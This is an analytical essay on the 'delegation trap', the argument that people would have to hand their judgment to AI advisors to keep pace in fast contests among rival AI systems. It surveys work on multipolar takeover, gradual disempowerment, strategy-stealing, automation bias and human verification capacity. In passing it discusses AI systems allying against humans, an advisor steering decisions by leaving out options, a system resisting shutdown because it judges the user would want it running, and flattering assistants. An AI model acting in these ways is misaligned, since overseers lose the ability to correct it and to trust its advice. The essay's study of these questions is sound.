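# The delegation trap: relying on AI advisors to keep pace with rival AI systems

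## The argument that keeping pace means handing over judgment

The delegation trap is an argument about human control in a world where several powerful AI systems compete. People in such a world may get brief chances to influence the rivalry by backing one side, brokering an agreement, or cutting off computing power that every competitor needs. According to the argument, people could act in time only by leaving the analysis, the choice or the action itself to their own AI systems. They would then lose the independent judgment that made the chances worth having.

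In this argument, a window is a limited period in which an action can still change an outcome. Tempo is how quickly competitors decide and act. An AI advisor is an AI system that analyses a situation and recommends actions to the people who formally decide. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users or developers intend. Human agency is people's capacity to set goals, understand their options and change course on their own judgment.

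### Why several AI systems might leave people a chance

Hope for windows starts from a multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or AI-equipped actors hold power and none dominates. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that such a future is probably safer for humans than one with a single victor. Suppose each new advanced system has a one in ten chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity's chances are roughly one in ten. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them are aligned, and people can also join coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humans could become casualties of a long war among AI systems, and their preference for a multipolar outcome depends on such wars being rare.

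Mistakes may also be easier to correct with many AI systems than with one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that a single dominant system has to be aligned at the first attempt. Among many systems, a better successor can replace a faulty early one, and the others can contain a rogue as long as attack is not much easier than defence. The essay also gives the standard opposing worry that competition may erode alignment, because systems that spend effort on people may lose ground to systems that do not.

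Several systems can coexist only if the first does not eliminate the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce this to a comparison of three durations. Attack time (AT) is how long the leading system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival. Defence time (DT) is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence. Lag time (LT) is how far the rival's development trails the leader's. Both systems also pass through a takeoff period before they can do either, but the model assumes the same takeoff for each, so it cancels out. The leader can strike after AT, and the rival is safe only after LT + DT. A single victor therefore emerges when

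AT < LT + DT

and otherwise more than one system survives. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, all in the same unit and with a modest spread, the chance of a single victor is about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6 it is close to certain. The authors' provisional view is that attacks may well be quicker than defences and shorter than the lag, which favours the single victor. A larger number of rivals, each unsure whether it is ahead, pushes the other way, because every system then has more reason to defend than to attack.

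Multiplying all three durations in the inequality by the same factor does not change the result, so a contest can stay multipolar whether its attack time is thirty days or thirty minutes. People have a month between when the leader can begin preparing an attack and the attack itself in the slow contest, but only half an hour in the fast one. The model sets human intervention aside, so it does not include the time people need to deliberate, which does not shrink along with the other durations.

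The model also assumes that the systems do not bargain. The stated reason is that rivals hide their strength from each other and cannot trust each other to keep a deal. On the same account, a multipolar outcome would become more likely if bargaining did work. That outcome might also be worse for people. A forum essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that AI systems with conflicting goals would still find it easier to deal with each other than with us. In its example, a tribesman tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet him, and between two of his audiences they have already traded his offer away for concessions elsewhere. The essay adds that superintelligent systems might solve the problem of trust by jointly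 building a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals.

A commenter replied that colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies, and that some peoples fared better than others because of the allies they chose. The commenter also expected partly aligned AI systems to form a natural coalition with humanity. Historical analogies support both sides and don't settle what AI systems would do. The exchange does show how much depends on speed. The weaker party loses because the others complete many rounds of negotiation before its next turn. An obvious remedy is to send an AI negotiator that can keep up, but doing so is the first step into the delegation trap.

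### The premises and where they come from

Set out step by step, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Windows are short.
2. Unaided humans are too slow to use them.
3. AI advisors are fast enough.
4. People cannot check most of what the advisors do in the time available.
5. Unchecked reliance removes independent judgment.
6. So a window that people use in this way no longer serves human agency.

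Different authors supply different parts of the argument, usually for their own purposes. The first two parts come most directly from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. In another version, technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In military doctrine, the advantage of speed is explained by John Boyd's OODA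 loop, which models decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting against an opponent.

Premise 1 is true of some windows of opportunity but not others. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe opportunities that close early but stay open for years, such as the chance to set norms for autonomous weapons before countries build large drone armies. People can use those without an AI advisor. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives another reason to expect slower contests. A leader pulls away only if it can double its capability in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. If training a successor takes three to six months, a close race allows few such doublings. The essay acknowledges, however, that software built around a model can improve faster than the model. It also describes a cyberattack as the quickest route to dominance, and says political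 influence takes years to accumulate. The trap therefore applies only to fast contests, and how common those will be is uncertain.

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, compiled by the research group AI Impacts, gives a general argument for premise 3. In this argument, AI systems become better than humans at making decisions, whether in quality, cost or speed, so people hand most decisions to them wherever competence matters. The systems may also take decisions that nobody gave them, and humans lose control of the future. Its example is driving, where human control of a car may soon be a disadvantage and a rarity. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more guarded about how much AI advice can speed up decisions. They think very capable advisors might help a great deal, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. If they are right, adding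 an advisor saves only part of the time, and anyone who wants to save the rest has to shorten the human part of the process.

Much of premise 4 comes from *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by the alignment researcher Christiano (2023). He pictures an economy in which AI systems run warehouses, write most code, handle litigation and would fight a war, and in which hardly any human understands the most important domains. People who cannot follow a system's decisions tend to judge it by its results, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring because events move too quickly for humans. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion through economics in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating work keeps falling, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall, and competition makes it privately rational to deploy what nobody has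 verified. They warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may have the same blind spots.

Premise 5 is the most contested. Christiano himself does not think it is inherently bad for people to rely on things they cannot understand. Most of us have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works and trust that somebody had sensible reasons for the way it is arranged. His concern is whether the systems that humanity trusts deserve that trust. The main counterargument AI Impacts lists is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far more capable than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" for them.

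That counterargument is strongest where people can see how things turned out and try again. The user of a route planner finds out on each journey whether the directions worked, and after a hundred journeys has good grounds for trust. In a contest between AI systems, an opportunity to act may come only once, with no similar earlier cases to learn from. AI Impacts quotes a fitting analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no adult ally to help him tell an honest candidate from one who merely interviews well. A candidate's past performance on easier tasks would help the child somewhat, but it would not show how the candidate would behave once in charge of the fortune.

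The wording can obscure a gap between premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 concerns most of an advisor's work, but independent judgment may require checking only the part the decision depends on, which could be small. How much human agency this preserves depends on which tasks people hand over and what limited checking can find.

### Analysis, recommendation and execution

Delegation here means handing a task to an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for arrangements that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The broader sense is more useful for describing the trap, because people can let an AI system do their thinking while they formally keep the authority.

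Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the standard breakdown of what a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Designers can automate each function to a different extent. Delegation of analysis covers the first two functions. Delegation of recommendation covers selecting a decision that a person still has to approve, and delegation of execution covers implementation.

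Suppose a government learns that one of two rival AI systems is preparing to disable the other, and that it can still intervene until the attack begins. If the government delegates analysis to an AI advisor, the advisor reads the network records and reports what each system is doing. If it also delegates recommendation, the advisor ranks the possible responses. If it delegates execution too, the advisor cuts the network links or opens the negotiation itself. Delegating execution seems the most drastic step, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on tasks whose effects nobody can undo. But officials who keep execution in their own hands gain little independence if they know the situation only from the advisor's report. They are still practicing deference, which means acting on an AI system's judgment without being able to check it.

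Deference differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People who defer cannot check the advice, while people with automation bias could check it but do not, or discount contrary evidence they already have. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two errors that result from automation bias. In an error of commission, people follow incorrect advice, as when the officials cut off the wrong system although a record on the desk contradicts the advisor. In an error of omission, they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a third system that the advisor's report leaves out.

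The bias affects experts as well as novices, and training and instructions have not prevented it, according to Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. More reliable AI can also make it harder and more expensive for an organisation to motivate people to oversee it, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon presented in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

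The evidence is mixed on whether a short window makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. The effect may depend on the task, so time pressure alone does not establish premise 5.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on AI less when they have to reach their own decision before seeing the machine's. Explanations from the AI help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. Deciding first requires officials to do their own analysis, which they have no time for under premise 2. Rules that only require a human overseer have a poor record. A 2022 survey by Green of 41 such government policies, cited in *Faster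 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight the policies demand, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

### Ten analysts and 300 options

Suppose the government in the case above has ten analysts, each of whom needs two hours to check one possible response against the original evidence, and the AI advisor produces 300 responses. If the window lasts 12 hours, each analyst can check six responses, so the team checks 60, or 20 per cent. If the window lasts 1.2 hours, the team has 12 working hours in total, enough for six checks, or 2 per cent. But no analyst working alone can finish a two-hour check in 72 minutes, so the team will complete none of the six unless it can divide each check among several people.

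Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives the general form of this calculation for any occupation in which AI produces work that people must judge:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G), up to a maximum of 1

V is the human time available for checking, κ is the time it takes to check one item, G is the number of items, and m is the share of items that a mechanical test can cover without human effort. In the example, V is 120 hours in the long window and 12 in the short one, κ is two hours, G is 300, and m is zero.

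The fall from 12 hours to 1.2 illustrates premise 1 and matches the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine. The 300 options illustrate premise 3. Premise 2 depends on how long an analyst needs to devise a response from scratch, which the example does not state. If that is longer than two hours, the unaided team finishes fewer than 60 options in 12 hours and fewer than 6 in 1.2 hours. Whether that is too slow depends on the problem, since the government may need only one good option. The 20 and 2 per cent figures relate to premise 4. None of the figures relates to premise 5.

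The formula also shows what would weaken premise 4. Fifty analysts could check all 300 options in 12 hours, so the shortage in the long window is partly a matter of staffing. The same coverage in the short window would take 500 people, and they would have to share the work of each check. A mechanical test would help more, because coverage would then hardly depend on tempo. If the test could settle half of the options, coverage would be 60 per cent in the long window and 51 per cent in the short one. Loss of skill would strengthen the premise by raising κ. Gan and Gan model an organisation that keeps less human practice as its automated checker improves. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors in normal running but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With the weakest, it catches 86.8 per cent and 75 per cent.

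The analysts could check a random sample and infer the quality of the rest. This helps a good deal when faults are common. If 30 of the 300 options are faulty, the chance that 60 random checks miss them all is below one in a thousand, but with six checks it is about 53 per cent. If the advisor has misread the evidence in a way that affects every option, the first check would reveal it, provided the analysts use the original records rather than the advisor's summary. The team should also draw the sample after the advisor has fixed its list, so that the advisor cannot take care over only the options it expects people to examine.

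Sampling is much less likely to catch a single bad option, because the chance of finding it equals the share checked, 20 per cent or 2 per cent. The analysts can get round this by checking the advisor's top recommendation first, which fits into either window if they can split the work. If the recommended response passes, they know it is sound, but not whether it is better than the 299 others or whether the advisor left a better one off the list.

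The analysts could also refuse to choose anything they have not checked, which would preserve their judgment but lower the quality of their choices somewhat. If the options differ in merit, the analysts pick at random which ones to check, and each check reveals an option's merit, the best of 60 will on average rank about fifth among the 300, and the best of 6 about 43rd. In some crises the 43rd-best response would be good enough, so the analysts would not have to hand over their judgment. But against a rival that always acts on its best option, repeated choices of that quality could lose. On these numbers, the trap looks more like a trade-off than a strict dilemma, with independent judgment requiring a greater sacrifice of quality as the window shrinks.

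### Where each premise meets evidence

Direct evidence would require a rivalry among AI systems powerful enough to shape the future. Without that evidence, the premises can only be tested against narrower cases, several of which involve no rivalry between AI systems.

| Case | Premise | Question at issue |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute over AI advice, including gradual disempowerment and strategy-stealing | 5 | Do people who take advice they cannot check give up control? |
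| Maven, a military targeting system | 2 and 3 | How much faster does a staff with AI work than one without? |
| The Minab school strike | 4 | What can people check before they approve a strike? |
| Doctors who work with AI | 4 and 5 | Does routine reliance weaken the skill that checking needs? |
| Simulated international crises | 3 | Does fast advice resemble what human experts would choose? |
| Experiments on shared mistakes among AI models | 4 | Can a second AI system do the checking that people have no time for? |
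| Developers' plans for AI-run safety research | 4 and 5 | What remains for people to judge when AI systems do the research? |
| Computer-checked proofs and other narrow aids | 4 | How much of an advisor's work can a mechanical test cover? |
| Project Glasswing, a restricted model release | 1 | Can people use AI to lengthen a window? |
| Stock exchange speed limits | 1 and 2 | Can rules slow every competitor, and what does it cost to let a fast chance pass? |

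## The dispute over whether taking AI advice gives up control

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, started a long public argument about premise 5, that unchecked reliance removes independent judgment. The paper covers whole societies over years and the delegation trap concerns single decisions over days or minutes, but in both cases the disagreement is about whether people who leave decisions to obedient AI systems still control what happens.

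### Losing influence to AI systems that obey

Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. According to Kulveit and his colleagues, they also do so for a less visible reason: they need human labour and thought. A government that impoverishes its workers collects less tax, and it may face strikes or revolt if it angers them. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that gain by replacing people can spend some of the gains on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI loses ground to competitors who do.

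This process could occur even if every AI system obeyed its user and none conspired with other systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the paper by imagining a world in which everybody has a superintelligent system that obeys only them. Companies, governments and individuals would still have to let their systems act without them or lose to others who did. He doubts that rules requiring human oversight would help much, because overseers who know they are slowing the system down and cannot improve its decisions can expect to lose their jobs if they object.

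This would mean that the pressure to delegate starts long before any window opens. After several years of ordinary cost-cutting, the government with ten analysts might have only two left.

### Asking the advisor who is losing power

In a forum discussion of the paper, one sceptical commenter assumed that each AI system is aligned with the person it serves, and argued that powerful people would ask their advisors where a proposed arrangement would lead. If the advisor predicted that they would lose control, they would choose another. This does not depend on public spirit or on agreements between rivals, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power and would vote to keep it. The commenter saw nothing wrong with handing decisions to AI systems as long as people still decide how to spend the proceeds.

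Defenders of the paper questioned who would be asking AI systems for advice, since institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most of them. Prime ministers and chief executives already spend much of their time serving the institution they nominally lead, and an AI system that faithfully serves a ministry may not serve the minister's interests. Leaders may also prefer not to hear what an advisor would tell them. Another commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have warned him against price controls in Venezuela, but he either did not ask or did not listen.

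Even a leader who asks an AI advisor about losing power may not get a usable answer. One commenter imagined a well-behaved AI system telling its user that people are losing power and that only a drastic reform of government would stop it. The system then refuses to explain how to achieve that reform and offers mental health tips instead. It refuses because the advice might be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching. The example is a joke, but developers do train AI systems to refuse some requests, and whoever writes the rules for refusals decides what an advisor may tell everyone else.

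In the rejoinder closest to the delegation trap, one commenter argued that if AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision will not last. The commenter's simple model has two teams, A and B, each made up of people and an AI system. The people in A tell their system to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, on condition that they are sure to stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives the week, the commenter expected it to be A, with its people no longer in charge.

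The sceptic replied that B's condition costs almost nothing if B's system is aligned. The system can pursue power just as A's does, spend a tiny share of its resources on keeping its people alive, and defer to them later about what to do with the winnings. If alignment is still an open problem, B has to spend time on it. Suppose that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, that B spends one month on alignment, and that the effort succeeds half the time. B's chance of winning with its people in control then falls from one half to one sixth:

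(3 − 1)/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The sceptic thinks B faces this disadvantage only once. The other commenter expected it to continue, because trusting even a perfectly aligned system is risky without strong evidence that it is aligned, and such evidence may always be hard to get. A series of short windows supports the second view if each one calls for a new kind of plan that earlier checks did not cover.

Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, questioned whether good advice would be enough to end a contest. He imagined local powers in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The more sophisticated diplomats might race to commit themselves first, so that the others would have to give way. The less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. Mowshowitz thinks that asking an aligned AI system how to prevent gradual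 disempowerment might work as a fallback, but he worries that by then people may have taken irreversible steps, such as making very powerful systems generally available.

A sceptic can reply that people could ask the advisor whether they are losing control, which takes little time even when they must decide quickly. But people who cannot check the answer are deferring to the advisor on that question too, so asking helps only those who already have good grounds for trusting it.

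### Misaligned AI or a few powerful people

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the most convincing versions of the threat reduce to one of two familiar dangers, misaligned AI or the concentration of power in a small group. When wages disappear, the people who own capital will still receive its income, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. Most citizens might well lose influence, but a few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they would have truthful assistants to warn them of a coming catastrophe, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

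He also disputes that handing decisions to AI systems is a loss, since aligned systems could increase people's effective control over events. He compares insisting on human decisions with letting a ten-year-old make big choices. On this view, decisions only need to turn out as people would have wanted. The definition of human agency used for the delegation trap also requires people to understand their options and be able to change course, so a population could get everything it wanted and still lack agency in that sense. Part of the dispute over premise 5 is therefore about what people should value, which experiments can't settle.

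Davidson also makes the strongest argument he can for the paper's view. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and their AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Whoever deploys these systems gains an advantage. Users come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, sellers supply what users want, and the people who insist on truthful assistants become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that alignment would stay only partly solved for years while millions of AI systems worked on improving it.

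He also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, so much of the work can wait. This argument doesn't apply to the delegation trap, where people lack the time to respond.

### Letting AI systems compete while people deliberate

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more formal argument for the hope that people with aligned AI systems could compete with unaligned ones. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI system controls 1 per cent. People could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI system. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI system does, the groups and the AI system should all end up with equal shares, leaving people with 99 per cent.

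Using AI advisors to keep pace with rival AI systems depends on the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The word "stealing" comes from game theory. The aligned system searches for good plans as capably as the rival does, and the gains go to the people it serves, so nobody has to observe or copy the rival's plan.

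Christiano thinks the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail and regards unsolved alignment as the most important. Others would matter even if alignment were solved. A rival could threaten the ecosystems people need to survive, or manipulate the person whose wishes guide the aligned system. A minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, a threat the majority cannot usefully copy. People also want things other than long-run influence. If they devote a tenth of their resources to it while an unaligned system devotes everything, the unaligned system's share of influence could rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

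If the assumption holds, people can stay out of the contest while it lasts. Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition* develops this idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who leave it to their AI systems to make money, fight wars and keep them safe. Meanwhile they take their time working out what they want, and later direct the systems to use the influence they have accumulated to pursue it. In the delegation trap, people would likewise delegate analysis, recommendation and execution within the contest, but choose their goals themselves after the window had closed. They would act in time and still follow their own judgment, so the trap's conclusion would be false.

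Deliberation and competition are hard to separate completely. If Alice and Bob keep talking, each has a motive to manipulate the other, and the fear of manipulation may push both to race ahead. If they talk slowly while the contest moves fast, one of them may become far more powerful before they agree, and may then refuse terms that both would have accepted earlier. Competition also limits bad thinking to some extent, since people with badly mistaken beliefs tend to lose. Commenters on the essay disagreed widely about how often deliberation would go wrong. One thought it well over 50 per cent likely that people would be misled by bad ideas and have their AI systems lock in the results. Another guessed 10 per cent for mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and a further 10 per cent for harder ones.

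Some choices also have to be made during a window. A government that brokers an agreement between two AI systems has to know which terms it would accept, and one that backs a side has to know which outcome it prefers. Another commenter noted that in a strange enough situation, an AI system may be unable to infer what its user wants. The user then has to deliberate during the contest, which the separation was supposed to prevent. Christiano's proposal is therefore more helpful in windows when people mainly need to protect themselves or keep their resources than in those when the terms of a settlement will be permanent.

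### Plans people understand and plans they can only evaluate

Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's 2019 essay, objected that an AI system which respects its user's limited judgment will also respect the user's mistakes. A rival that pursues a distant goal directly is not limited in this way. Wei Dai's example is a person playing chess against a superhuman AI system. The person may see that the opponent is taking the better positions but be unable to do the same without handing every move to an AI system that plays only to win.

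Christiano answered that he means broad instructions, such as making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits. The system would follow the preferences the user would have after careful reflection. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that such a system is safe, and on broad ones to argue that it is competitive. Christiano acknowledged some inconsistent wording in an older essay but did not think it hid an important problem. Wei Dai also pointed out that such a system might resist a user who was physically trying to shut it down, if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that it might be wise to make such systems accept correction in all cases, which would protect human agency but bring back part of the competitive handicap.

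In the discussion, a commenter called riceissa, crediting Wei Dai, drew a distinction that bears on premises 4 and 5, between plans that a person can understand and plans that a person can only evaluate. People understand a plan when they grasp the reasons for it. They can evaluate a plan when they have some procedure for judging how good it is, usually with help from AI assistants, though they may receive only a score. Wei Dai added that assistants could also help with understanding, for example by answering questions until the person sees why the plan makes sense.

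Suppose the advisor in the 12-hour window recommends cutting off a data centre. The officials understand the plan if they can follow the evidence from the network records to the conclusion that this data centre is running the attack. If they rely on three other AI systems that rate the plan nine out of ten, they have evaluated it without understanding it. AI raters could get through all 300 options in either window, but the officials would then be trusting the raters instead of the advisor. Wei Dai argued that a system restricted to plans people understand cannot match superhuman strategies. If that is right, people who want to keep pace have to accept plans they can only evaluate, and use their independent judgment to choose the evaluation procedure instead. They can make that choice slowly, and test the procedure on problems with known answers, before any window opens.

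### What makes reliance on human experts tolerable

Patients follow treatments they could not have chosen, clients sign contracts they could not have drafted, and ministers approve regulations they have not read in full. Few observers would say that these people have lost their agency. These cases count against premise 5 unless it is qualified. They also show what reliance requires for people to stay in control.

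One safeguard is to consult a rival advisor. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere and gains nothing by agreeing with the first. In court, each side's lawyer looks for errors in the other's case. A government could likewise consult AI systems from several developers within minutes. But it would have difficulty telling whether the systems are independent, because models trained on similar data may share the blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

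Track records also help people judge advisors, and an AI advisor can build one faster than a surgeon can. They are less informative in a contest without precedent, but that is also true for human experts, since no diplomat had experienced a nuclear crisis before the first one. AI advisors are at a disadvantage here mainly because people have had much longer to learn how other people behave under pressure.

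Clients can dismiss a lawyer, and voters can remove a minister who listens to bad advice. The threat of dismissal keeps advisors careful if a replacement is available and the client discovers mistakes in time. When time is short and only an AI advisor is fast enough to help, dismissing it means giving up the chance to act. If an organisation's staff have lost the skill to take over, dismissing it is difficult even when there is plenty of time.

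Human advisors also share many interests with the people they advise. Doctors can lose their licences, and civil servants usually live under the laws they help to draft. An AI advisor has no comparable personal stake, so people have to rely on its alignment instead. The forum discussion included a more hopeful comparison with shareholders, who often know little about what their companies do, even though the companies mostly serve their interests. But auditors, courts and a stock market protect shareholders, and audits and lawsuits take months or years.

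Civil servants are the closest parallel to an AI advisor. Ministers usually choose among options that officials have prepared, so an official who leaves out an option influences the decision without making it. Ministers can find out what officials left out by consulting political advisers, outside experts and interest groups, but each consultation takes time.

### Measuring who decides

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the US research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure such shifts in power. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle an outcome if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive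 coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

For example, in a committee of five that decides by simple majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Seats held by AI systems | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | Minimal coalitions made up only of AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
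| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

When AI systems hold two of five seats, people still have a majority, but only one of the ten possible three-vote majorities is all human. If one person dissents, the other two need an AI vote to reach a majority.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency: organisations can remove people from decisions, organisations can give AI systems decision-making power, or AI systems can shape which options reach the people who decide. The third, agenda control, is the main risk when people delegate analysis and recommendation but keep the final decision. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the research, Boudreaux calls it practically invisible, because people never learn about the options that the AI excluded. For example, an AI advisor could decide what a committee of five people votes on, and a count of the votes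 would not reveal its influence.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be a small group of human rulers or a group of AI systems, so this condition alone does not settle the disagreement between Davidson and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to recover control from AI systems: the systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure, and that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making.

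Boudreaux suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because people may have stopped thinking or the advice may be good.

### An experiment with advisors, coaches and delegates

People may also override advice that would have served them well. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, examined this with 243 people in 81 groups of three, who bargained over coloured chips. Each player had private values for the colours. On each turn one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined, and the game ended after nine turns. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

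- An advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could also ignore the help on any turn.

When asked which they would use again, 44 per cent of participants chose the advisor, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach, while 21 per cent wanted none of them. Yet the advisor had the smallest measured effect on results. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved about 54 per cent of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it lost significance after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10), so the evidence that delegation improved results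 is suggestive at best.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with an advisor used it for 55 per cent of their offers and changed 29 per cent of the offers it recommended, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30 per cent of players with a coach changed an offer after hearing its comments. But other figures in the study fit this explanation less well. Accepted trades that began with AI help created almost as much joint value in the advisor games as in the delegate games (3.20 against 3.29). The gap was larger for trades that people proposed unaided (2.68 against 3.11), and changes to the AI's offers cannot directly account for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's offers improved trading for everyone, but acknowledge that stronger bargainers may have chosen to play unaided when the alternative was a delegate.

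Time pressure probably contributed. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Players with an advisor or coach had to read, think and act in the time left, while the delegate made the move itself. The short turn put the two kinds of help that left people in charge at a disadvantage, much as one would expect from the delegation trap. The advisor might have done better with a longer turn or a faster model.

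The score also counted only the value of the chips. Players who preferred small, even trades may have cared about fairness, but those trades lowered their scores. Their preference for the advisor does not show that they would knowingly accept a worse result to keep control, because the instructions did not tell them that the AI outperformed human players. The stakes were also low, since a player who kept control and bargained less well received only a slightly smaller bonus, whereas in the contest between teams A and B the weaker team does not survive the week.

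## The Maven targeting system and the doctrine of deciding faster

Soldiers can lose a battle by thinking slowly, whereas the bargaining players risked only a small bonus. Armed forces have made fast decisions part of their doctrine, and the US military applies this doctrine through the Maven Smart System, software that finds possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. Maven provides some evidence on premises 2 and 3, that unaided people are too slow and that AI advisors are fast enough, although none of the wars in which it has been used so far has been a contest between rival AI systems.

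### Boyd's loop

John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, was a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In the final version of his diagram, which appears in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the four steps work as follows:

1. **Observe.** A pilot or an organisation takes in outside information, including the effects of its own earlier actions.
2. **Orient.** It works out what the information means in the light of previous experience, cultural traditions and even genetic heritage.
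3. **Decide.** It chooses a course of action, which Boyd calls a hypothesis.
4. **Act.** It carries out the choice, which Boyd calls a test, and the result is something new to observe.

A further arrow runs from orientation back to observation, because what people already understand affects what they look for. Another runs from orientation straight to action, because experienced people often respond without a separate decision.

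Boyd was speaking of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas. If one side needs ten minutes for a cycle and its opponent needs four, the slower side observes at minute 0 and acts at minute 10, after the opponent has acted at minutes 4 and 8. The slower side is then responding to a situation that no longer exists. Its next cycle begins with events it cannot explain, and its mistakes accumulate. If both sides halve their times, the opponent still acts twice in each of the slower side's cycles, so neither has gained anything.

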